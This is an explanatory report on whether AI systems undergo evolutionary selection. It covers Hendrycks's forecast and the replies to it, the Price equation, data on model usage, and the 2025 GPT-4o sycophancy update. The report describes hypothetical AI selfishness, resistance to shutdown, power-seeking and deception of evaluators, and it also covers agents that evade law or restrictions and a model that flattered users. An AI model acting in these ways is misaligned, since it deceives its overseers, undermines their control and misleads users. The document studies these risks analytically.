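# Early evidence of evolutionary selection among AI systems

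## The forecasts and how selection is measured

In natural selection, the make-up of a population changes because some members leave more copies or descendants than others. Charles Darwin described it in animals and plants, but its logic does not require genes or cells, and later scholars have applied it to languages, technologies and firms. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, as the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich recount in *The Selfish Machine* (2025).

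In the present-day version, developers release many artificial intelligence (AI) models, users take up some and drop others, and programmers build new systems out of the ones that did well. Some writers forecast that, over the long run, this competition will favour systems that spread well over systems that serve people well. This does not require any system to plan, because a trait that helps a system spread becomes more common whatever its origin. The better-known argument from "instrumental convergence" does rely on planning, since it assumes that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep itself running and to gather resources.

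### The argument from competition

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, sets out the forecast in full in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). His premises are that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. If both hold, the most influential AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) will probably be selfish.

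In this argument, a system is "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. One of Hendrycks's examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. This trait spread because flukes that had it left more offspring, without any malice toward the ant.

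In Hendrycks's scenario, ordinary business decisions lead from today's market to selfish AI. Firms give their agents open-ended goals with side-constraints. A careful firm tells its agent never to break the law, while a careless one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has and a few more, so it does better whenever an undetected offence would be profitable, and rivals copy what works. Managers check an agent's output closely at first, then stop after a year without errors because checking costs money. Firms that refuse to delegate fall behind firms that delegate. Once AI systems develop their own successors, generations could follow one another within minutes, and the original designers' intentions would soon have little influence. Building a well-behaved system does not stop this, because another developer's less well-behaved one can outcompete it.

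Hendrycks labels the story hypothetical. Its weak point is the assumption that the looser agent earns more even after accounting for fines, lost customers and regulation. That depends on the market, and nobody can settle it from general principles.

Hendrycks's list of traits that might spread is more useful for measurement. It includes real usefulness, because people adopt products that help them, and also the mere appearance of usefulness. People who rate a model's answers reward what they believe to be correct, so a model can get higher ratings by telling them what they already think, which researchers call sycophancy. The list also includes self-preservation, because operators will more readily switch off a system that is easy to remove than one their daily work depends on. Hendrycks also lists power-seeking, since an agent with more influence and resources can do more for its owner and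 so be adopted more widely.

Hendrycks compares AI systems with web browsers. Internet Explorer died out after years of errors and broken pages, while Chrome spread so widely that Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology. This competition gave users faster and safer browsers. Competition for users does harm only where what attracts users differs from what serves them, and people can measure that difference.

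### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a second form of the forecast in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They discuss AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve, and they distinguish two settings. In a breeder setting, people choose the criteria of success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem setting, AI systems spread by their own success in an open environment, and human control erodes. They draw on biology and on decades of experiments with self-copying computer programs to argue that selfish replication in an ecosystem setting reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even among very simple systems.

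An AI system therefore need not be highly intelligent to be dangerous. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of the PNAS paper, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without having a brain. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes Müller and colleagues, who suggest that the complexity an AI system needs for sustained evolution may be a more critical milestone than artificial general intelligence, the point at which AI matches people across all cognitive tasks.

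Müller and colleagues do not consider breeding safe either, for two reasons. First, animal breeders selected for traits that left their control over the animals intact, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a more able system may also be better at deceiving its evaluators or evading restrictions. Second, imperfect control over reproduction selects for whatever evades it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. However, this happens only if the systems that escape control also reproduce. Resistant bacteria take over because they keep dividing in the patient, but a model that fails a safety test and then sits unused on a developer's disk leaves no descendants.

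### The objection from domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet these conditions, since they vary, their puppies resemble them, and some leave more puppies than others. Yet many breeds became meek and obedient because breeders wanted those traits and killed aggressive animals or kept them from mating.

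Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of equivocation. They say his argument begins with a definition of natural selection broad enough to cover dog breeding, but ends with conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Hendrycks had dismissed the difference between natural and artificial selection as having little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but they think it almost entirely determines which traits will spread.

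The two philosophers consider a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test, many biologists regard even the house cat as only partly domesticated, since most cats choose their own mates. The philosophers think AI systems easily meet the test because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. A population "goes feral" when it regains control of its own reproduction. The philosophers agree with Hendrycks about feral AI systems: if they competed for survival and resources over many generations without supervision, they could well come to strive for dominance and resist being switched off.

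The other half of the objection is that AI systems are changed with foresight. Mutations in DNA arise without regard to their effects, whereas engineers change AI systems with some understanding of the likely result, often in large leaps. Engineers also borrow from rivals, so lines of descent mix. Boudry and Friederich use a scheme by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, such as how faithfully things are copied and how much their success depends on their own characteristics. On that scheme, the evolution of AI is far from the standard biological case because of its planned changes and borrowing.

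Market competition does not change their conclusion. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has far more uses and its inner workings are opaque even to its makers. They also warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe", since an army could breed AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction.

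Deception is the hardest case for this position. A system might behave well under evaluation because evaluators decide its future. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with a reason to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so selection has not explained where the selfishness came from. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris, in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), describes a mechanism that avoids this circularity. In his model, AI systems design their descendants, while people decide how much computing power each descendant receives. If human approval rises with a system's real merit and, separately, with its ability to mislead evaluators, selection favours both. This can happen without any system starting with a hidden motive, as long as some variants leave a better impression than they deserve. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests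 instead of human judgement.

Control of reproduction, then, does not guarantee the traits that the controllers want. Müller and colleagues add in their own answer to Boudry (*Reply to Boudry*, 2026) that evaluators can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour, which may not reveal a rare catastrophic failure. That exchange was mostly about how near the danger is. These arguments do not answer one objection from Boudry and Friederich. For deception to build up by selection, it has to grow over many generations without provoking developers to select against it, and the two have seen no convincing reason to expect that.

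Other writers dispute which traits selection would produce. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) accepts that natural selection produces a drive to dominate, but concludes that AI systems need not have it because they did not evolve that way. It sees the danger in chatbots that confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme. If users prefer such chatbots, selection may favour them without any struggle for dominance. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which inherited behaviours compete under environmental risk and the one with the highest long-run compounded growth wins. A mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour can outgrow either kind alone, so selection need not lead to complete selfishness. In *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, Ramsey and Tao (2026) share the alarm about AI evolution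 but reject Hendrycks's explanation of it. Looking only for selfish machines could therefore miss other dangers.

### What would count as reproduction

All these authors appeal to the conditions for selection set out by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. In his 1970 wording, which Boudry and Friederich quote, individuals differ in form and behaviour (variation), the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). Together, these conditions produce selection. A variant's fitness is how much it contributes to the next generation of its population.

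Hendrycks uses a looser second condition called retention, which requires only that later versions tend to resemble earlier ones. This can happen without exact copying, because a developer who trains a new model from scratch still reuses architectures, data and training environments that worked before, and one system can imitate another's behaviour. Almost any series of models would meet this condition, so it is more useful to ask whether a particular trait is retained. A new model may resemble its predecessor in its command of grammar but no longer flatter users, in which case flattery was not inherited.

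Several things could count as an individual in AI evolution, each with its own kind of parent and generation, whereas biologists who study dogs rarely have to ask what an individual is.

| Individual | What it can pass on | Its parent | One generation | Possible measure of fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model in a developer's series | Training data, methods, sometimes weights | The preceding model, with ideas from rivals | From one release to the next | Use, or investment in a successor |
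| A derivative | Weights and the behaviour they produce | The model that its maker modified | One round of modification | Number of further derivatives |
| A system prompt | Text | The prompt that someone copied or rewrote | One rewriting | Number of agents that run on it |
| A product version | Features, defaults, tone | The preceding version | One update | Share of users |

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A derivative is a model made from another by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), adding an adapter (a small trainable add-on), merging it with other models, or compressing it. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. A lineage is a model or agent together with all its descendants.

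In their letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) count memories, tools, code and policies among the things that an agent might pass on. They propose that regulators ask of any AI deployment, "Can this system become a lineage?" An assessor would look for inheritance, a source of variation, selection pressure, the ability to create new instances, and access to the outside world through browsers, cloud services or similar channels. Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent, which would make much of the measurement easier.

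The result can depend on what is counted as the individual. When a company replaces an old model and moves all its customers to the new one, the product survives but the old model does not. A trait can also become more common among chatbots because of what users choose, while becoming less common among derivatives because of which models programmers choose to modify.

User share is also only an indirect measure of reproduction, because an assistant can grow by doubling its users without producing any offspring. Boudry and Friederich, following Godfrey-Smith, class growth without distinct acts of reproduction as a marginal case of natural selection and give empires as an example. Usage figures are still informative because a widely used system runs in more copies and its developer has more reason to build a successor.

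### The Price equation

A formula that George Price published in the 1970s separates two ways in which the average of a trait can change. The average can move because variants with more of the trait spread faster than the rest. It can also move because descendants differ from their parents. The Price equation adds the two together:

$$\Delta \bar z \;=\; \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\, z\right) \;+\; \sum_i x_i^{\text{sel}}\,(z_i' - z_i)$$

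Here $z_i$ is the amount of the trait in variant $i$, $x_i$ is that variant's share of the population, and $f_i$ is its fitness. A bar marks an average over the population, and $\Delta \bar z$ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The share of variant $i$ after selection is $x_i^{\text{sel}} = x_i f_i/\bar f$, and $z_i'$ is the average trait among its descendants.

The covariance on the left of the plus sign is the selection term. It is positive when variants with more of the trait also have higher fitness. The sum on the right is the transmission term, which Harris calls the mutation term. For AI it includes every change developers make on purpose.

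The new average is the sum of the descendants' traits weighted by the new shares, $\sum_i x_i^{\text{sel}} z_i'$. The change in the average is this sum minus the old average, $\sum_i x_i z_i$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_i x_i^{\text{sel}} z_i$ splits the change into two parts. The first is the sum of the changes in shares, weighted by the parents' traits, and it equals the covariance. The second is the sum of the differences between descendants' and parents' traits, weighted by the new shares.

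In an invented example, three assistants each have a flattery score and a growth factor. The flattery score might measure how often a model praises poor work in a test, and the growth factor is next year's number of users divided by this year's.

| Assistant | Share of users | Flattery score | Growth factor | Share after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2 | 0.9 | 44.6% |
| B | 30% | 4 | 1.0 | 29.7% |
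| C | 20% | 6 | 1.3 | 25.7% |

Mean flattery starts at 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.40. The average growth factor is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.3 = 1.01. Multiplying each assistant's share by its growth factor and dividing by 1.01 gives its new share, shown in the last column. With these new shares and unchanged assistants, mean flattery is 3.66 ÷ 1.01, or about 3.62. The selection term is about 3.62 − 3.40 = +0.22.

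Now suppose that each developer replaces its assistant with a successor that scores 0.5 lower. The transmission term is −0.5, and the mean falls to about 3.12 even though users moved towards flattery. Anyone who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the market selects against flattery. A cut of about 0.22 would have left the average unchanged, and a smaller cut would have let it rise. The opposite error is also possible, because a rising average may come entirely from developers' choices.

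The equation holds for any population with complete records of descent, but it does not identify the causes of a change. The selection term would still be +0.22 if Assistant C had grown because it was free, or because a phone maker installed it on every handset. Flattery may also be a correlated trait, one that changes because it is tied to another trait under selection. For example, users may have chosen C for its warm tone and got the flattery along with it. With only three assistants, the whole pattern could also be the result of drift, a change in a population's make-up by chance, without any trait having an advantage.

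Researchers can separate these explanations in a laboratory. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately satisfied Lewontin's conditions, making the system prompt the only thing that agents inherited. They compared their arithmetic markets with a neutral control, which keeps the copying and variation but removes selection, so any trend in it must come from chance or from the way copies change. Nobody can rerun the real chatbot market without selection, so studies of real use need other comparisons, for instance between models that cost the same and reach users through the same channels.

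A single step of the equation does not give a forecast either. If the trait is fitness itself and descendants exactly match their parents, average fitness can never fall, which biologists call Fisher's fundamental theorem. In the example, the average growth factor would rise from 1.01 to about 1.03. Average fitness can fall once descendants differ from their parents. Harris shows that among AI systems that design their own successors, fitness may even decline towards zero, because a successful system can design poor descendants. Long-run success depends on how a system's whole line of descendants fares, so a model's popularity this year is a weak guide to it. Harris recovers the upward trend by assuming that fitness has a ceiling and that every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of successors just like itself. Fitness then concentrates on the highest value that the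 population can reach.

The transmission term is likely to be much larger for AI than for animals. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares three kinds of change in a mathematical model. If individuals keep the behaviour they inherited, a population can take arbitrarily long to adapt when the best behaviour is rare at the start. If individuals improve their inherited behaviour by learning, that delay disappears. Adaptation is fastest when agents also search among alternative improvements, provided that learning is effective enough. This supports Boudry and Friederich's view that directed change is powerful, but it does not settle who directs the change. While developers direct it, a large transmission term lets them correct what the market rewards. If AI systems came to redesign themselves, the same fast adaptation would serve whatever aims guided the redesign.

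### Five claims inside the forecast

The forecast bundles together several statements that could be true or false separately. Five of them are open to test.

1. Lewontin's conditions hold for AI systems. The disputed part is inheritance, which researchers have to show for a specific trait in a specific kind of individual.
2. Differences in spread depend on traits and not mainly on chance, price or distribution. If assistant C owes its growth to the phone maker, its flattery has merely come along for the ride.
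3. The traits that spread include ones people would reject. Selfishness in Hendrycks's sense would qualify, and so would flattery, deception of evaluators or a talent for making users dependent.
4. Developers' corrections are weaker than selection. In the terms of the Price equation, the selection term pushes an unwanted trait up by more than the transmission term pulls it down.
5. People are losing control over which systems multiply. A population would then be moving from a breeder setting towards an ecosystem setting.

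Claims 4 and 5 are easy to confuse because developers can act on both terms of the equation. Claim 4 is about actions that change the transmission term, such as training flattery out of the next version. Claim 5 is about whether people keep the power to change the selection term by withdrawing a model. Withdrawing a flattering model, for example, sets its fitness to zero.

Hendrycks's conclusion needs all five claims. Boudry and Friederich grant claim 1, at least in its minimal form, and object to the last three, especially claim 5. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry restates the position in a form that Müller and colleagues could largely accept, which is that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Even without a feral population, claims 2, 3 and 4 could still hold while people control every copy. People would then have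 chosen, release by release, products that served them worse than the alternatives they passed over.

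## Shifts in which AI models people use

Usage records bear most directly on the first two claims because they show which models people adopt and which they drop. Two platforms supply most of the public data. Hugging Face is a website where developers publish and download open-weight models, whose weights anyone can copy and modify, and its data track this copying and modification. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes customers' requests to any of several hundred open and closed models. Its data track how much models are used, since it logs the price of each request and the number of tokens (word fragments) the model reads and writes.

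### Downloads and derivatives

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models from November 2023 to March 2026. It identifies derivatives by a tag in which the maker names the parent model, and excludes those with five downloads or fewer. Three model families have led in turn. Models from the French company Mistral were the parents of 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, by which time Llama had fallen to 11%.

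*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers models of every kind, including image generators and text classifiers. It tracks 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share fell sharply once hobbyists and online communities began adapting image generators, and the market became much less concentrated. Concentration rose again in 2025 as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and Qwen gained share.

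The two records differ on the size of China's lead. In Lambert and Brand's data, Chinese models had 1.15 billion of 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, or 56%. Longpre and colleagues give China only 17.1% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, just ahead of the United States at 15.8%. Part of the gap comes from Lambert and Brand's later date, and part from how downloads are attributed. When someone repackages a Qwen model to run on a laptop, Longpre and colleagues' national ranking counts the downloads under the repackager, who is often an individual or an online group with no country. Both records show China overtaking the United States at about the same time.

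### Tokens and money

The shift was faster on OpenRouter. Lambert and Brand had data on the ten most-used open models of each month, and the Chinese share of these models' tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Llama's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero in August, which means only that no Llama model made the top ten. DeepSeek's share fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026, when a model Xiaomi had released in December already had 27.2%.

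Two larger studies cover closed models as well. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at OpenRouter and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed 100 trillion tokens, mostly from the year to November 2025. It found that most groups of new users abandon a model within a few months. But about 40% of the people who first used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still active in the fifth month. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that the first model able to do a particular job keeps the customers who needed it, because those customers build their systems around it. If so, a later model that is just as good could still fail to win them.

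In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) analyzed 380 trillion tokens processed through OpenRouter from January 2024 to April 2026. They estimate that OpenRouter accounts for about 2% of the world's token use and warn that it probably overrepresents developers and sophisticated users. The average account used more than five models, and 70% of accounts used at least two providers. A change in a model's share therefore often reflects the same customers moving some of their tasks between models, rather than one group of loyal users outgrowing another.

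Borri and colleagues also measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, which runs from near 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly. The index for models' shares of tokens fell from 1,058 to 333, equivalent to going from about 9 equally popular models to 30. The index for developers' shares of spending rose from 1,996 to 3,436, equivalent to going from 5 firms with equal shares to 3. Of the ten models with the most tokens, 35% were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 85% of the ten leading developers.

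OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November 2026, up from 7.18 trillion in a comparable week a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, with 111 trillion tokens, and the other three were American, with 19 trillion. A year earlier, only one of the top nine was Chinese. The rankings stop at ninth place, so they don't show which models handled the remaining 80 trillion or so tokens. OpenRouter also has no record of traffic that goes directly to a developer's own service, of consumer apps such as ChatGPT, or of models that companies run on their own machines. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a measure because its users and models are a limited selection and it overrepresents models that customers can't easily reach elsewhere.

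### Turning shares into a growth advantage

A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 50% to 51% are the same in percentage points, but the first requires a variant to double against its rivals. Biologists who track competing variants therefore use the odds, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is a variant's share. Suppose the number of new Qwen derivatives multiplies by $a$ each month and the number of all others by $b$. The odds then multiply by $a/b$, and their logarithm rises by $\ln(a/b)$. Over $t$ months the average growth advantage is

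$$s=\frac{1}{t}\left[\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right]$$

Qwen's log odds rose from ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60 to ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.80, an increase of 5.40 in 25 months, or about 0.216 a month. Since $e^{0.216}$ is about 1.24, the ratio of Qwen's derivatives to everyone else's grew about 24% a month.

The same calculation works for any pair of shares. 智通财经's *里昂：中国AI模型占token用量份额升至约65%* (2026), a Chinese financial-news report, gives more recent shares of token usage for all of OpenRouter, supplied by the broker CLSA.

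| Variant and measure | Start | End | Months | Growth advantage per month | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, new derivatives | 1% (Jan 2024) | 69% (Feb 2026) | 25 | +0.22 | Lambert and Brand |
| Llama, new derivatives, from its peak | 44% (Aug 2024) | 11% (Feb 2026) | 18 | −0.10 | Lambert and Brand |
| Llama, new derivatives, from the first month on record | 25% (Nov 2023) | 11% (Feb 2026) | 27 | −0.04 | Lambert and Brand |
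| Chinese models, tokens of the top ten open models | 2.8% (Nov 2024) | 72.7% (Jan 2026) | 14 | +0.32 | Lambert and Brand |
| Chinese models, all OpenRouter tokens | 22% (Jan 2026) | 65% (Sep 2026) | 8 | +0.24 | 智通财经 |
| Chinese models, all OpenRouter spending | 6% (Jan 2026) | 30% (Sep 2026) | 8 | +0.24 | 智通财经 |

These numbers are large in evolutionary terms but fragile, because each depends on only two months. Qwen's starting share of 1% is rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, which puts its growth advantage between 0.20 and 0.24. Llama's decline looks more than twice as steep when measured from its best month. The starting date can even change the sign of the growth advantage. Borri and colleagues report that open models had 84% of OpenRouter's tokens in the first week of 2024, when the platform was tiny, and 48% in mid-April 2026, which gives a growth advantage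 of −0.06. Aubakirova and colleagues put the open share at about a third in late 2025, and starting from then gives roughly +0.13.

An average can also obscure changes in the growth rate. Lambert and Brand describe Qwen's share as settling at 40% or more from May 2025 and growing slowly after that. If it was about 40% in that month, Qwen's growth advantage over its rivals has halved, from 0.26 before then to 0.13 since.

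A variant can lose share while its use grows, because share is a relative measure. Closed models from the four leading US laboratories had fallen to 23% of OpenRouter traffic by July 2026, but their absolute use was still rising, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

The calculation treats "being a Qwen derivative" as a trait with the value 1 or 0, so the change in the trait's average is the change in Qwen's share. When that share rises, the selection term in the Price equation is positive by arithmetic. This does not show which property of Qwen models people were choosing.

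### Price, size and other reasons for a shift

Ability is the most obvious explanation for these shifts. Lambert and Brand compare adoption with ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The best Chinese open model passed the best American one there in December 2024, shortly before use of Chinese models rose sharply on OpenRouter. The lead in ratings was small but the lead in use became huge, which Lambert and Brand attribute to people choosing whichever open model is best. That would be selection for ability, which is welcome, although Arena votes may reward flattery as well as competence.

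Price is the main rival explanation. CLSA puts the discount on Chinese models at about 80%, but the discount alone cannot explain the timing. In mid-2025, closed models still handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, although they cost about six times as much as open models that reached about 90% of their performance, according to figures in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. CLSA's shares of tokens and spending also imply that Chinese models cost about 23% as much per token as the rest in both January and September 2026, while their share of tokens tripled. Customers may have needed time to act on an old discount, or the cheaper models may have become good enough for more tasks, and the shares are consistent with both explanations.

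Estimates of how strongly customers respond to price depend on whether researchers compare different models or follow the same models over time. Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But expensive models tend to be better, which masks the effect of price. Borri and colleagues followed the same models over time and found that a 10% price cut was associated with about 12% more use. Free use also distorts the data. xAI's models had so much of it for a time that Aubakirova and colleagues excluded them from one comparison.

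Size affects downloads because small models are cheap to run and easy to modify. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as all the models of six competing developers together. Lambert and Brand correct for this with a relative adoption metric, which divides a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same number of days after release. Comparing models at the same age also removes the head start of older ones. This metric changes the ranking. After 180 days, GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, had 20 times the downloads of the tenth-ranked model, while DeepSeek V3.2 never matched that model. Yet DeepSeek V3.2 came second by number of requests in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service* (2026), a study of companies that host open models for others. A large model can be heavily used despite few downloads if most people access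 it through such companies.

Licences and ease of access also affect how much each model is used, even when models behave the same. Lambert and Brand attribute much of Llama 3's early success to its permissive licence and range of sizes.

A model's share also depends on who is choosing. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models*, identified 157,446 scientific papers whose authors had used a language model in their research. Among papers that used a single family, GPT's share fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026, when Qwen reached 22.0%. After adjustment for other differences, 37.1% of the 2026 papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model, against 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. More Chinese papers would therefore raise Qwen's share even if no researcher switched models. A growing number of Chinese users does not fully explain the shift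 on OpenRouter, where Chinese models' share of tokens among American companies alone tripled between mid-January and July 2026, to about 58%, according to platform data reported in 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*.

Some of the counted downloads don't reflect anyone's choice of model. Automated software tests download the same models repeatedly. For example, the tests for vLLM, a popular package, download an obsolete Meta model each time they run. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day, and for most comparisons they count only downloads of models less than a year old. Lambert and Brand count every request for a file. They filtered out abnormal spikes in the data up to July 2025 but not in the later data, so automated traffic is most likely to distort their figures for the most recent growth. Spam also distorted their counts of derivatives in June 2024, the month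 they first place Qwen ahead as a parent of derivatives. Qwen's later lead is far too large and has lasted too long for spam to explain, but June 2024 is not a reliable date for the start of its rise.

### One brand, many models

A usage share for "DeepSeek" or "Qwen" combines releases that differ from one another. Chu (2026) reports in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash led OpenRouter in the week ending 11 October 2026, with 41 of 172 trillion tokens. Two weeks later a newer version, V4.1-Flash-1017, had overtaken it with 33.6 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. By 22 November the newer version had 65 trillion tokens and the older one 15.4 trillion.

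The older version's share fell from 24% to 7% in six weeks, a growth advantage of about −1.0 a month. The combined share of the two versions rose from 24% to 38%, an advantage of about +0.5 a month. Whether V4.1 Flash looks like a failure or a success therefore depends on whether one counts versions or brands. Any difference in behaviour between the two versions belongs in the transmission term. The token counts also don't distinguish customers who chose the new version from any who followed a default setting.

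Some older versions remain in use after newer ones are released. Qwen2.5-72B, from 2024, was still among the most requested models in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service*. A brand's share at any moment therefore combines the use of several generations.

### The random-copying benchmark

Popularity can shift a great deal even when no variant is better than any other. Alexander Bentley, Matthew Hahn and Stephen Shennan made this point about culture in *Random drift and culture change* (2004). In their model, each of $N$ people picks a variant, such as a baby name. At each step, most people copy someone chosen at random from the previous step, and a few invent something new. A few names become very common, most stay rare, and the common ones keep changing. The researchers found much the same lopsided distribution in records of first names, ancient pottery decoration and patents. Random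 copying can therefore serve as a neutral control for historical records.

In the sample of *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service*, the five leading model families account for 87% of requests among the families shown. Random copying produces similarly lopsided shares, so this concentration is weak evidence of selection. Random copying also produces steady turnover in any top ten, so the finding of Borri and colleagues that most leading models drop out within twelve weeks is not evidence of selection by itself.

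The size of a rise is more informative. Under random copying, a variant's expected share at every later step equals its share today. A variant that starts at 1% therefore has at most a 1 in 69 chance of ever reaching 69%, because a higher chance would push its expected share above 1%. Qwen's rise is weaker evidence of selection than these odds suggest, since people study Qwen because it won. If a hundred families each started at 1%, it would not be surprising for one of them to rise this much by chance.

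The speed of Qwen's rise is a stricter test of whether chance alone could explain it. In the standard approximation from population genetics, ignoring new inventions, a variant that climbs from about 1% to 69% by chance takes on average about $0.95N$ steps, where $N$ is the number of independent choosers. If 1,000 makers of derivatives each choose a parent independently once a month, the climb takes about 80 years. Qwen took 25 months. Thousands of people publish derivatives, but they read the same leaderboards and follow the same tutorials, so the number of independent choosers is much smaller. Nobody knows how small, but it would have to be about 26 for chance alone to explain Qwen's rise.

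That is only a rough calculation. Lambert and Brand, Longpre and colleagues, and Aubakirova and colleagues do not compare their records with random copying. A proper test would be to simulate random copying with the real release dates and a realistic number of choosers, and then check whether the observed shares change faster than the simulated ones.

### Claims 1 and 2

For claim 1, the record of derivative models shows variation among models and differences in reproduction, with some becoming parents far more often than others. Establishing inheritance requires testing the derivatives themselves, because a tag identifying the parent does not show that the derivative inherited any particular behaviour from it.

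The evidence for claim 2 is mixed. Shifts this large and fast are unlikely to be drift, so people probably chose the winning models because of something about the models themselves, their price or their distribution. The best-supported reasons are ability, low price and convenient size. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that users also like open models for role-play, which makes up more than half of open-model use in their data, partly because these models have fewer content restrictions. However, they could not read any of the conversations, and the same models were also cheap, which could explain the preference instead.

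To separate such explanations, researchers would need behaviour scores for many models that match in price, size, ability and release date. A dozen brands are too few. The hundreds of model versions in OpenRouter's logs might be enough, but the logs don't measure how models behave towards users.

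## Traits that users reward in chatbots

Product histories and experiments give some evidence of how chatbots treat users and how users respond. Most of it concerns sycophancy, and the best-documented case comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

### How an update made GPT-4o flatter its users

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company makes these updates. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some signals measure correctness or safety, and others measure whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal shapes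 how the model behaves.

The April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

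OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and usage with other users'. The group seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour also went well, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

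The Decoder, citing a New York Times investigation, gives a harsher account than OpenAI's. It reports that a candidate known inside OpenAI as "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says some testers worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to users' response than to the specialists' doubts.

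OpenAI began rolling out the new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

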